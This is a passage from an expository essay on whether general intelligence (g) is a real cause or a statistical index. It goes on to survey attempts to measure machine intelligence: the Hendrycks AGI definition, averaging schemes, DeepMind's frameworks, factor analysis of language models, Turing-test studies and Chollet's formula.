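Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, made this objection to Spearman on a larger scale. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), he realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. His "sampling theory", which he first illustrated with dice, treats the mind as a large number of small elements called bonds. A bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds.

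Suppose there are 1,000 independent bonds of equal importance, and each test uses half of them. Two tests will share about 250 of the 500 bonds that each uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the bonds and another a fraction *q*, they correlate on average at √(*pq*). Tredoux (2025) derives this formula from Thomson's assumptions in *A Gaggle of g's*. It has the same form as Spearman's product of two loadings, with √*p* and √*q* as the loadings, so it also predicts the constant ratios that Spearman looked for in his table. Yet ten tests that each use half of the 1,000 bonds would all share only about one bond.

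Mutualism offers a different explanation, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory may learn words faster, and knowing more words may then make new material easier to remember. In this way, abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated without a common source. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, say the model also explains why performance in early childhood poorly predicts later intelligence.

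If mutualism or the sampling theory is right, *g* is an index, a weighted total of other things. Van der Maas and his co-authors compare it to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but does not cause economic growth. They also compare it to an index of health. Nobody expects to find a gene for general health or a place in the body where it is located, and on their view the search for a gene or brain area for *g* is equally hopeless. Working memory, one of the components, may still have identifiable mechanisms in the brain.

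The choice of tests matters much more if *g* is an index than if it is a cause. The three imaginary tests add up to 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*. If a psychologist adds another test of *a* and *b*, the total becomes 3*a* + 3*b* + 2*c*, a different quantity that may rank people differently. If *g* were a real common cause, an extra test that drew on it would only make the estimate of *g* more precise.

Van der Maas and his co-authors argue that no set of tests is the correct one for an index, and that psychologists should choose whichever best serves a purpose, such as predicting success at school or work. They allow that the total might even include the number of books a person owns. If people insist on saying that such a total measures intelligence, then intelligence is whatever the tests measure. Boring had offered the same definition as a starting point until psychologists knew more. Van der Maas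 and his co-authors derive it from a theory about how abilities develop, so their case for it depends on that theory being right.

### The case for a real cause

Defenders of *g* reply that Thomson's bonds are general intelligence under another name. Tredoux points out that any bond can add to the score on any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability. He is right that Thomson's model needs this assumption, and that people with many strong bonds would do better at nearly everything. But the sum of a thousand independent bonds is still not a single thing that a geneticist could look for. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* also doesn't need the assumption, since each ability is no help on one of the tests.

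A more serious problem for Thomson comes from very simple tasks. Telling two notes apart, or pressing a button when a light comes on, would seem to need few bonds. If a task used 1 per cent of them and an intelligence test used half, the two should correlate at only about 0.07. Spearman's correlations for pitch are far higher. Tredoux reports that Eysenck (1987) compared the bonds theory with studies of reaction time and of the brain's electrical responses, and found the theory unlikely. Thomson's supporters could answer that a task that looks simple may use much of the brain. This is hard to refute because nobody can count bonds, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen complained that the theory was too vague to test directly.

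Test scores alone probably can't show which of the two models is right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that the models are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the workings of the brain in radically different ways. Knowing which tests have the highest loadings doesn't help much either. Kovacs and Conway (2019) note that *g* is almost the same, statistically, as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on skills already learned. Reasoning could be either the common cause or the kind of task that uses the most bonds.

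Brain scans have not settled the question either. Akbay describes research in which the parts of an IQ test that loaded most highly on *g* also correlated most strongly with the amount of grey matter in the brain. A defender of *g* would expect this, but so would Thomson, since a test that uses more bonds would presumably use more of the brain. Other results conflict. Early scans showed less brain activity in people with high IQs, while a later study found more activity in the networks needed for a task when the task was hard. People with quite different brains can also have the same IQ.

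### What would make a test valid

If *g* might be only a total, it is unclear what a test must do to measure intelligence well. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard account of construct validity in 1955. On their view, a term such as "intelligence" gets its meaning from a theory that connects it with other concepts and with several ways of measuring it. A theory might include the claims that intelligence grows during childhood and helps people learn unfamiliar material. Psychologists then check whether test scores match the theory's predictions. If they don't, either the test or the theory is flawed.

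In 2004 the Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter version. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this definition because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Correlating with the right things is not enough to make a test valid.

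A test can do well by one standard and fail the other. In the example with three abilities, the total score might rise with age and predict success at school, as a theory of intelligence said it should, which would satisfy much of what Cronbach and Meehl asked for. But no general ability causes the three scores, so the total fails Borsboom's standard as a measure of *g*. The individual tests could still be valid measures of *a*, *b* and *c* in combination.

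Even if *g* is real, it might not be part of anyone's mind. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) discusses a view he and two colleagues defended in 2003, that standard models of test scores support causal claims only about differences between people. Differences in *g* could explain why one person scores higher than another, even if *g* plays no causal role in how either of them solves a problem.

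### The charge of circularity

Akbay argues that intelligence testers never had an independent standard to correct their tests against. Binet checked his scores against teachers' opinions. Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's scale into English, doubted it until he saw that its results matched his assistants' assessments of the children at a training school. When Terman revised his test in 1937, he judged the new version by its agreement with the old one. Binet had built his test to avoid relying on teachers' opinions, so David Wechsler, whose scales became the main rivals to Terman's, asked how success at school could show that the test was valid, but he went on using the same kinds of evidence.

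The bell-shaped curve of IQ scores has a similar history. Terman found in 1916 that scores on his test were distributed almost symmetrically around the average, and inferred that intelligence varies continuously from dull to bright. But he had chosen the questions, and harder or easier ones could have produced a different curve. In 1937 he and Maud Merrill admitted that they had to assume the curve to build the scale, a difficulty they called "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

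A measure that starts out circular can still improve. Akbay's own example is the thermometer. Its predecessor, the thermoscope, responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and nobody had a perfect instrument to compare it with. Scientists used imperfect instruments to learn about heat, used what they learned to build better instruments, and repeated the process. Defenders of intelligence tests can point to similar corrections. By 1911 Binet and Simon had removed tests that turned out to depend on schooling. Wechsler noticed that a child who stayed equally far below average, by the usual statistical measure, would have an IQ of 76 at six but 84 at fourteen, so he replaced the old quotient with a score based on a person's distance from the average for their age.

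Akbay replies that these corrections made the rankings more consistent without explaining what the tests rank. By contrast, thermometers and the theory of temperature improved together, and temperature came to mean something other than what the mercury does. Borsboom (2006) made the related complaint that psychologists still analysed tests much as they had in the 1950s.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the tests measure a known attribute, but a weaker objection to using them. Binet chose his tests by trying them on children whose condition seemed clear. He could then test a child whose parents and school disagreed, and the result might be more reliable than either opinion. How the child fared afterwards would help show whether it was.

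### What the scores predict

IQ scores are fairly stable over a lifetime. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, a correlation of about 0.7. If scores at both ages follow a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of the people who are above average at 11 will still be above average at 80.

Scores also predict success at school, with correlations that psychologists often put at around 0.5. Akbay objects that this isn't independent evidence, because school examinations and intelligence tests contain similar tasks. He has the same doubt about occupational status, which depends heavily on education. Test scores also help to cause the success they predict if a school uses them to decide who gets the best teaching.

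Performance at work is a better check, since most jobs are less like an exam. Akbay, citing books from 1998 and 2000, puts its correlation with test scores at around 0.2. At that correlation, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average scores would be above average at their jobs, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's influential 1998 review put the correlation at 0.51, which would mean about 67 of every 100. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the evidence and estimated 0.31, or about 60 of every 100.

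Much of this disagreement is about how to correct the raw figures. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which makes any real correlation look weaker, and researchers still usually correct for this with Spearman's method. If a test correlates at 0.2 with ratings whose reliability is 0.5, the corrected figure is 0.2/√0.5, or about 0.28. Employers also tend to hire people with higher scores, so researchers never see how the rejected applicants would have performed. Sackett and colleagues thought that earlier reviews had overcorrected for this.

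Even the highest of these figures would show only that the total is useful among people like those who took the tests. It wouldn't show that *g* is a cause, because a well-chosen index can also predict things. Boring respected this limit when he wrote that an animal that learns a maze shows a special ability, and that psychologists could not count the maze as an intelligence test until they had observed a correlation between maze learning and intelligence. Because neither crows nor earthworms have taken the tests, his definition can't explain why almost everybody would call a crow the more intelligent.

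## Scoring machines against a profile of human abilities

Unlike crows, chatbots can take intelligence tests written for people. They can define "boredom", repeat a list of digits or finish a number sequence, and an examiner can mark their answers as Binet marked a child's. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure general intelligence in machines by comparing them with people, one ability at a time.

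*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of those abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. Most modern intelligence tests follow this theory.

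Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the theory and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They then graded GPT-4 and GPT-5, language models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025. Language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text.

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
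| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft novel from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
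| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The auditory task in the table is much like the one Spearman gave to schoolchildren in 1904, and GPT-5 got no points for it. Neither model got any of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts. One such question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

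Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed test. Anybody can grade a system by hand, using the best questions available at the time, so two graders may reach different totals. The lack of a fixed test also makes cheating harder. Companies sometimes train their models on published test questions, and a grader who suspects this can reword them. The published totals, including the 57 per cent, apply only to the two models graded and not to the AI systems of 2026.

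GPT-5's worst result is in storing new memories. Users can work around this by giving it a long document again each time they discuss it. Similarly, a model that can't reliably recall a fact can search for it online. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI systems look more general than they are.

The total also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* concern memory, and GPT-5 is weak in all three. If memory had counted as one domain and the resulting eight had been weighted equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65 per cent. The paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. In the terms of the dispute over *g*, the total is an index, and changing its components changes what it measures.

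The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100 describes somebody highly proficient in everything they test, which takes more than a degree. A history professor who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would score below 100.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose one system scores 50 per cent in all ten domains, while another scores 100 per cent in five and 0 in the other five. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the arithmetic mean, which is 50 per cent for both systems. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It is also 50 per cent for the first system, but it is 0 for the second, because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero.

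An arithmetic mean lets high scores make up for low ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the warning into the formula. If a system's scores in *n* domains are *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the generalised mean is

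*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The number *p* determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati doesn't choose one value, but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. These are the percentages for the two models, starting from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57:

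| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole range | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 for storing memories. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so the calculation works. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8. The final figure of 24 depends less on this choice, since using a true zero would only reduce it to about 22.

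The choice of mean also affects which improvements look important. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 per cent.

To support the stricter measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the scores depend on how hard the makers chose to make the puzzles. Fourati also points out that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. But if a poor working memory makes a system reason badly, its reasoning score is already lower, and a formula that penalises imbalance penalises the same weakness again.

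The arithmetic mean gives too high a score to a system with a crippling gap, but stricter averages such as the geometric mean can give people scores that are far too low. Someone deaf from birth might score 0 for auditory processing, which would make their geometric mean 0 however brilliant they were. Dividing abilities more finely makes this worse. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 per cent when Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean within that domain, because it failed one of the five narrow abilities. Most people would fail something on a long enough list, such as judging music.

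### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind have proposed two ways of comparing machines with people without relying on a single average. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate performance and generality separately. Level 0 is no AI, and an "Emerging" system at level 1 is at least as good as an unskilled person. Systems at levels 2 to 4 ("Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional") reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system at level 5 outperforms everyone. They rated the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow system at level 4. They rated ChatGPT as a general system at level 1, because it wrote short essays competently but did worse at most other tasks.

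In "Levels of AGI", a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and no public system had done so when the paper was written. According to the paper, classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks, which it doesn't provide.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues award up to 10 points for speed. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still record it.

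The researchers propose testing each faculty with several kinds of task, keeping the tasks secret and having an independent party check the results. Secrecy is a practical defence against anything like the book of right answers, since a system can't have memorised answers to questions it has never seen. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the researchers would report what percentage of them the system beats in each faculty. So far they have published no scores for real systems, only imaginary profiles to show what the results might look like.

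The 2023 framework compared machines with adults who already had the relevant skill, so only fluent, literate adults counted for a test of English writing. The 2026 framework uses a sample representing all adults with at least a secondary education, many of whom will be poor at a given task. But it is more demanding about breadth, because it requires checking every faculty for weaknesses, whereas a Competent AGI in the 2023 framework needed to do well only at most tasks. Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value in real life, while Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate one faculty, and admit that nobody has yet shown how each faculty relates to practical work.

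Requiring a machine to beat the median person in all ten faculties sets a standard well above ordinary human intelligence, because almost everybody is below the median in at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, about one person in 11 would be.

Burnell and colleagues also have to decide what counts as part of the machine. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the two. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Including tools can also spoil a test, since a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system may search the internet. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz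 then measures how well both can search.

### One factor across 39 models

*g* began as a pattern in scores, so researchers can look for the same pattern in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems) as the tests. Developers rarely report results on all 14, so the data include only 42 per cent of the possible scores. The main analysis uses the 19 models with results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

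Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among the models. If the five benchmarks were unrelated, the best total would capture about 20 per cent of that variation. Krakauer's total captured 90 per cent, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent that psychologists typically find in people. On this evidence, language models have a stronger general factor than people do.

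Much of that strength comes from models improving over time. Companies build each model to improve on the last, so later models are better at nearly everything, and any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Cars' top speeds, brakes and radios also all improved over a century, but nobody would conclude that some general ability of cars was responsible. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement, the factor's share fell to 77 per cent.

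Krakauer also compared models released close together. For seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on the five benchmarks. For seven from April to September 2024, it explained 77 per cent. A separate analysis of four later models, using only four benchmarks, gave 64 per cent, but four models are too few for a statistical test. His explanation is that companies had all been building larger versions of much the same thing, then began to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning.

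The general factor in each group of seven models is unlikely to be due to chance. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component exceeded 58 per cent only about one time in 20. The fall from 92 to 77 per cent is less reliable, because one or two unusual models could account for much of it. Rising scores could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two groups, and models differ less as they approach full marks on a benchmark, which can weaken correlations even if no model has specialised. The rise in scores also shows that a weaker general factor doesn't mean weaker models. The factor's share measures how closely abilities vary together, so a group of models that were uniformly bad at everything could have a very strong general factor.

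Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which gains in one skill come with losses in another. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But his factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. Because those differences cancel out within each model, the average correlation between five benchmarks would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs. The correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative, because it may reflect a real difference between models that reason well and models that don't.

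Even a strong factor across models need not mean what *g* means across people. Krakauer points out that people in a psychological study come from a natural population, whereas companies engineer each model with knowledge of earlier ones. They train their models on much of the same internet text and try to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which AI systems' abilities correlated closely with the amount of computing used to train them. The factor could therefore largely reflect how much each company spent. Krakauer also describes an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor but preferred to call it achievement, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new.

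### Human tests and non-human test-takers

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a psychological test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. They argue that an intelligence test is also made for a particular population. Its makers chose the questions and worked out the scoring by testing people, so they have evidence only about what the scores mean for people. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

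The technical requirement is measurement invariance. In a simple model, a person's score on a question is

score = α + λ × ability + error,

where α reflects how easy the question is and λ how strongly the answer depends on the ability. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If α or λ differs between people and machines, the same score can indicate different levels of ability. Repeating a long list of digits is hard for people, and those who do it well tend to reason well too. A simple program can repeat a million digits without reasoning at all, so λ for its reasoning ability is zero, and its perfect score reveals nothing about how it reasons.

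Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests, which often ask about each trait in both directions. Suppose one question asks whether you are talkative and another whether you are quiet, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A program that always answers 5 scores 5 on the first question and 1 on the second, because the examiner reverses the scale for the second. Its average is 3, close to the human average, so it seems to have a normal personality. Researchers have found that some language models answer like this.

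Professional exams can mislead for a related reason. Examiners don't test many things they can take for granted in human candidates, such as not inventing court cases. Sühr and colleagues mention the publicity after language models took the American bar exam, and three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake, AI-generated cases. A good exam result is evidence that a human candidate also has the abilities the exam doesn't test, because tested and untested abilities usually go together in people, but they may not in a machine.

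The best reply is that a test can show what a machine can do without revealing any hidden trait. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as a system's average success over some range of tasks. A robot that plays handball, badminton and polo well does so whether or not it has something called athletic intelligence. Similarly, a grader can find out whether GPT-5 can summarise a novel it saw yesterday without establishing measurement invariance.

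Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough, since of two systems with the same average, one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They propose plotting success against difficulty, and calling a system more general the less its successes are spread out along the scale. Used alone, this measure would favour a system that could do only the easiest tasks, because its successes would be close together, so it has to be combined with a measure of how much the system can do.

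This reply justifies a modest use of the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues can say that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on their list, which is based on a well-educated adult. But they also describe the tests as a way to find out whether machines have the abilities that underlie human thought, and that claim does need evidence that the tests work the same way for people and machines. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, because models that learned from the same data often keep the same order when researchers rebuild a test with new questions. People and language models don't learn from the same data, so a machine that beats most people on one set of problems may lose to them on another set that looks much the same.

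## Pass-or-fail tests for machines, and tests of learning

A score out of 100 depends on which abilities it covers and how much each one counts. Many researchers have hoped to avoid these choices by finding a single task that only an intelligent machine could do. The best known is a guessing game that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950.

*Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought an answer should begin by defining "machine" and "think". But he wrote that basing the definitions on common usage would mean settling the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a closely related one in less ambiguous words.

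In Turing's game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead, for example by claiming that his longest hairs are about nine inches. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The pass mark is the man's success rate, so if he fools the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to do so in 30.

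Turing's new question is an explication of the old one in Carnap's sense. It is much more exact, but its similarity to the old question is less certain. Turing assumed that a machine could not do as well as a person in open conversation without whatever makes people intelligent, and that interrogators would ask questions that reveal it.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

Later researchers proposed tasks that are harder to fake with talk. MIRI lists three of them as possible operational definitions of AGI.

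In the coffee test, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012, a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee. It has to find the coffee and the machine and learn what the buttons do. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, inspired the test by predicting that nobody would ever build such a robot. A machine without a body fails however well it reasons, and some people would fail too. The test is also a good measure of general intelligence only if kitchens vary too much for anyone to prepare a robot for all of them. A robot trained in ten thousand kitchens might be able to make coffee anywhere but do nothing else.

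Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes as the other students do and earn a degree. A degree is good evidence that a human student can learn, because students usually arrive knowing little of what the course covers. A language model's training data may already cover most of the syllabus, so the model could graduate without learning anything at the university.

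Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to replace Turing's test with an employment test. A machine would pass if it could do the economically important jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson required only the ability to automate these jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. Luke Muehlhauser, who preferred this test to the others, suggested a standard list of jobs with a vocational exam for each. He admitted that this was a bit unfair, since no single person could pass all the exams.

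The employment test relies on wages being a good guide to which abilities count, but raising one's own children demands a good deal of general intelligence and pays nothing. Nilsson's wording also leaves open whether one machine has to do all the jobs. If a separate program for each job is enough, something like the Kludge AI could pass.

### Two milestones

Chess once seemed to be a test of this kind. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues called it "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. I.J. Good was still making a similar claim in 1976. Newell observed that people use perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning to play chess, so a machine that played well would presumably need them too.

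Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, writes that researchers learned little, if anything, about human thought from this success. They had learned how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor that knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

Turing's game remained a milestone for longer. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) described an online version in which GPT-4 persuaded people that it was human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that a machine had passed a stricter version.

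In the stricter version, each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then said which was human. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research, and analysed 1,023 games. They tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They tested two of the models both with minimal instructions and with a persona. For the persona, the model was instructed to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, write very short messages without full stops, and not pretend to know much about the world. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

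| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

An interrogator who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73 per cent of the time, so it passed. But a rate that far above half also means that they detected a difference between the model and the people, and attached the wrong label to it. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right in almost three games out of four.

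These figures are hard to interpret as measurements of intelligence. The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without improving its reasoning, partly by having it hide what it knew. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that some people judged to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Most made small talk, and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the more accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. They add that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. The interrogators'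 reasons make this argument less convincing, because they suggest that many did not look past the surface.

Whether a machine passes also depends on the version of the test. A five-minute typed conversation would not have been enough to win the $100,000 offered by the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1990. MIRI expected the conditions to include fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and interpreting sound and pictures.

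### Moved goalposts, or a misread sign

The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". Others have called this the AI effect. On this reading, critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it, so no machine will ever satisfy them.

Chollet thinks the critics were right about the machines, and that people had misinterpreted the test. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability they could have used to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore a reliable sign of general intelligence in people, but not in a machine that reaches the same standard by another route. Professional exams are misleading tests of language models for the same reason.

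Chollet's reading fits chess better, because people could check it. If general ability had come with skill at chess, Deep Blue's builders could have put the machine to other work. Newell and his colleagues had allowed for this outcome in 1958, when they wrote that there might be a very effective trick that was as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no prospect of one. Similarly, Muehlhauser says that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, and would not have thought of the "cheats" Google used, such as mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

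But the idea that a test is only a sign of intelligence is easy to abuse, because a critic can always call a machine's method a trick after it succeeds. Chollet quotes Reed's remark that people stop regarding a machine's performance as intelligent once they know how it works. This is a poor reason to drop a criterion, since somebody may one day explain how a human brain plays chess. Anyone who proposes a test can guard against both mistakes by saying in advance which other abilities should come with a pass, so that people can look for them afterwards.

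### How to buy skill

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that no fixed task can be a test of intelligence because developers can give a system as much skill at that task as they like.

One way to make a machine pass a test is to build in the knowledge it needs. An engineer who solves a puzzle from an IQ test can write the solution as a program, which will then solve the puzzle every time. The intelligence was the engineer's, and Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which somebody writes a proof.

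The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a table that pairs situations with good responses and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike its entries. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat some of the best players in the world. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

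So Chollet defines intelligence by how a system acquires its skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. He offers this definition as a useful target for people who build AI and, like Carnap, doesn't claim that it is the one true definition.

### Chollet's formula

His formula turns this idea into a number. In a simplified notation, a system's intelligence is the average, over a set of tasks, of

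value × skill × Σ [probability × difficulty / (priors + experience)],

where Σ means adding up the results for every course of training that would bring the system up to the required skill. Several of the terms refer to the shortest computer program that can do the task well enough, which Chollet calls a solution. The length of that program measures how much information the task demands.

- Value: how much we care about the task. Chollet calls this choice subjective, and gives no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life if the aim is to measure humanlike intelligence.
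- Skill: the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- Probability: how likely each successful course of training is. A system that learns the task only half the time gets about half the credit.
- Priors: the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. If the solution is 1,000 bits long, and somebody with access to the untrained system would need only 700 more bits to write it, the priors are 0.3.
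- Experience: the amount of information about the solution that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the solution's length. Only information that is relevant and still new to the system counts, so a slow learner that needs to see the same thing repeatedly has to count it each time.
- Difficulty: how far the solution goes beyond both the system's starting state and what would have been enough in training. It is the fraction of the solution that somebody would still have to write if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

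Chollet illustrates the last term, which is the least obvious, with a system that learns to label points on a line. The training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The task is difficult in Chollet's sense because the shortest rule that fits the training points gives the wrong label for the new one.

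Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.3 and learn a task with a difficulty of 0.4. The first needs experience of 0.5, so its fraction is 0.4/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.5. The second needs experience of 1.3, so its fraction is 0.4/(0.3 + 1.3), or 0.25. All else being equal, the first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both end up equally good at it.

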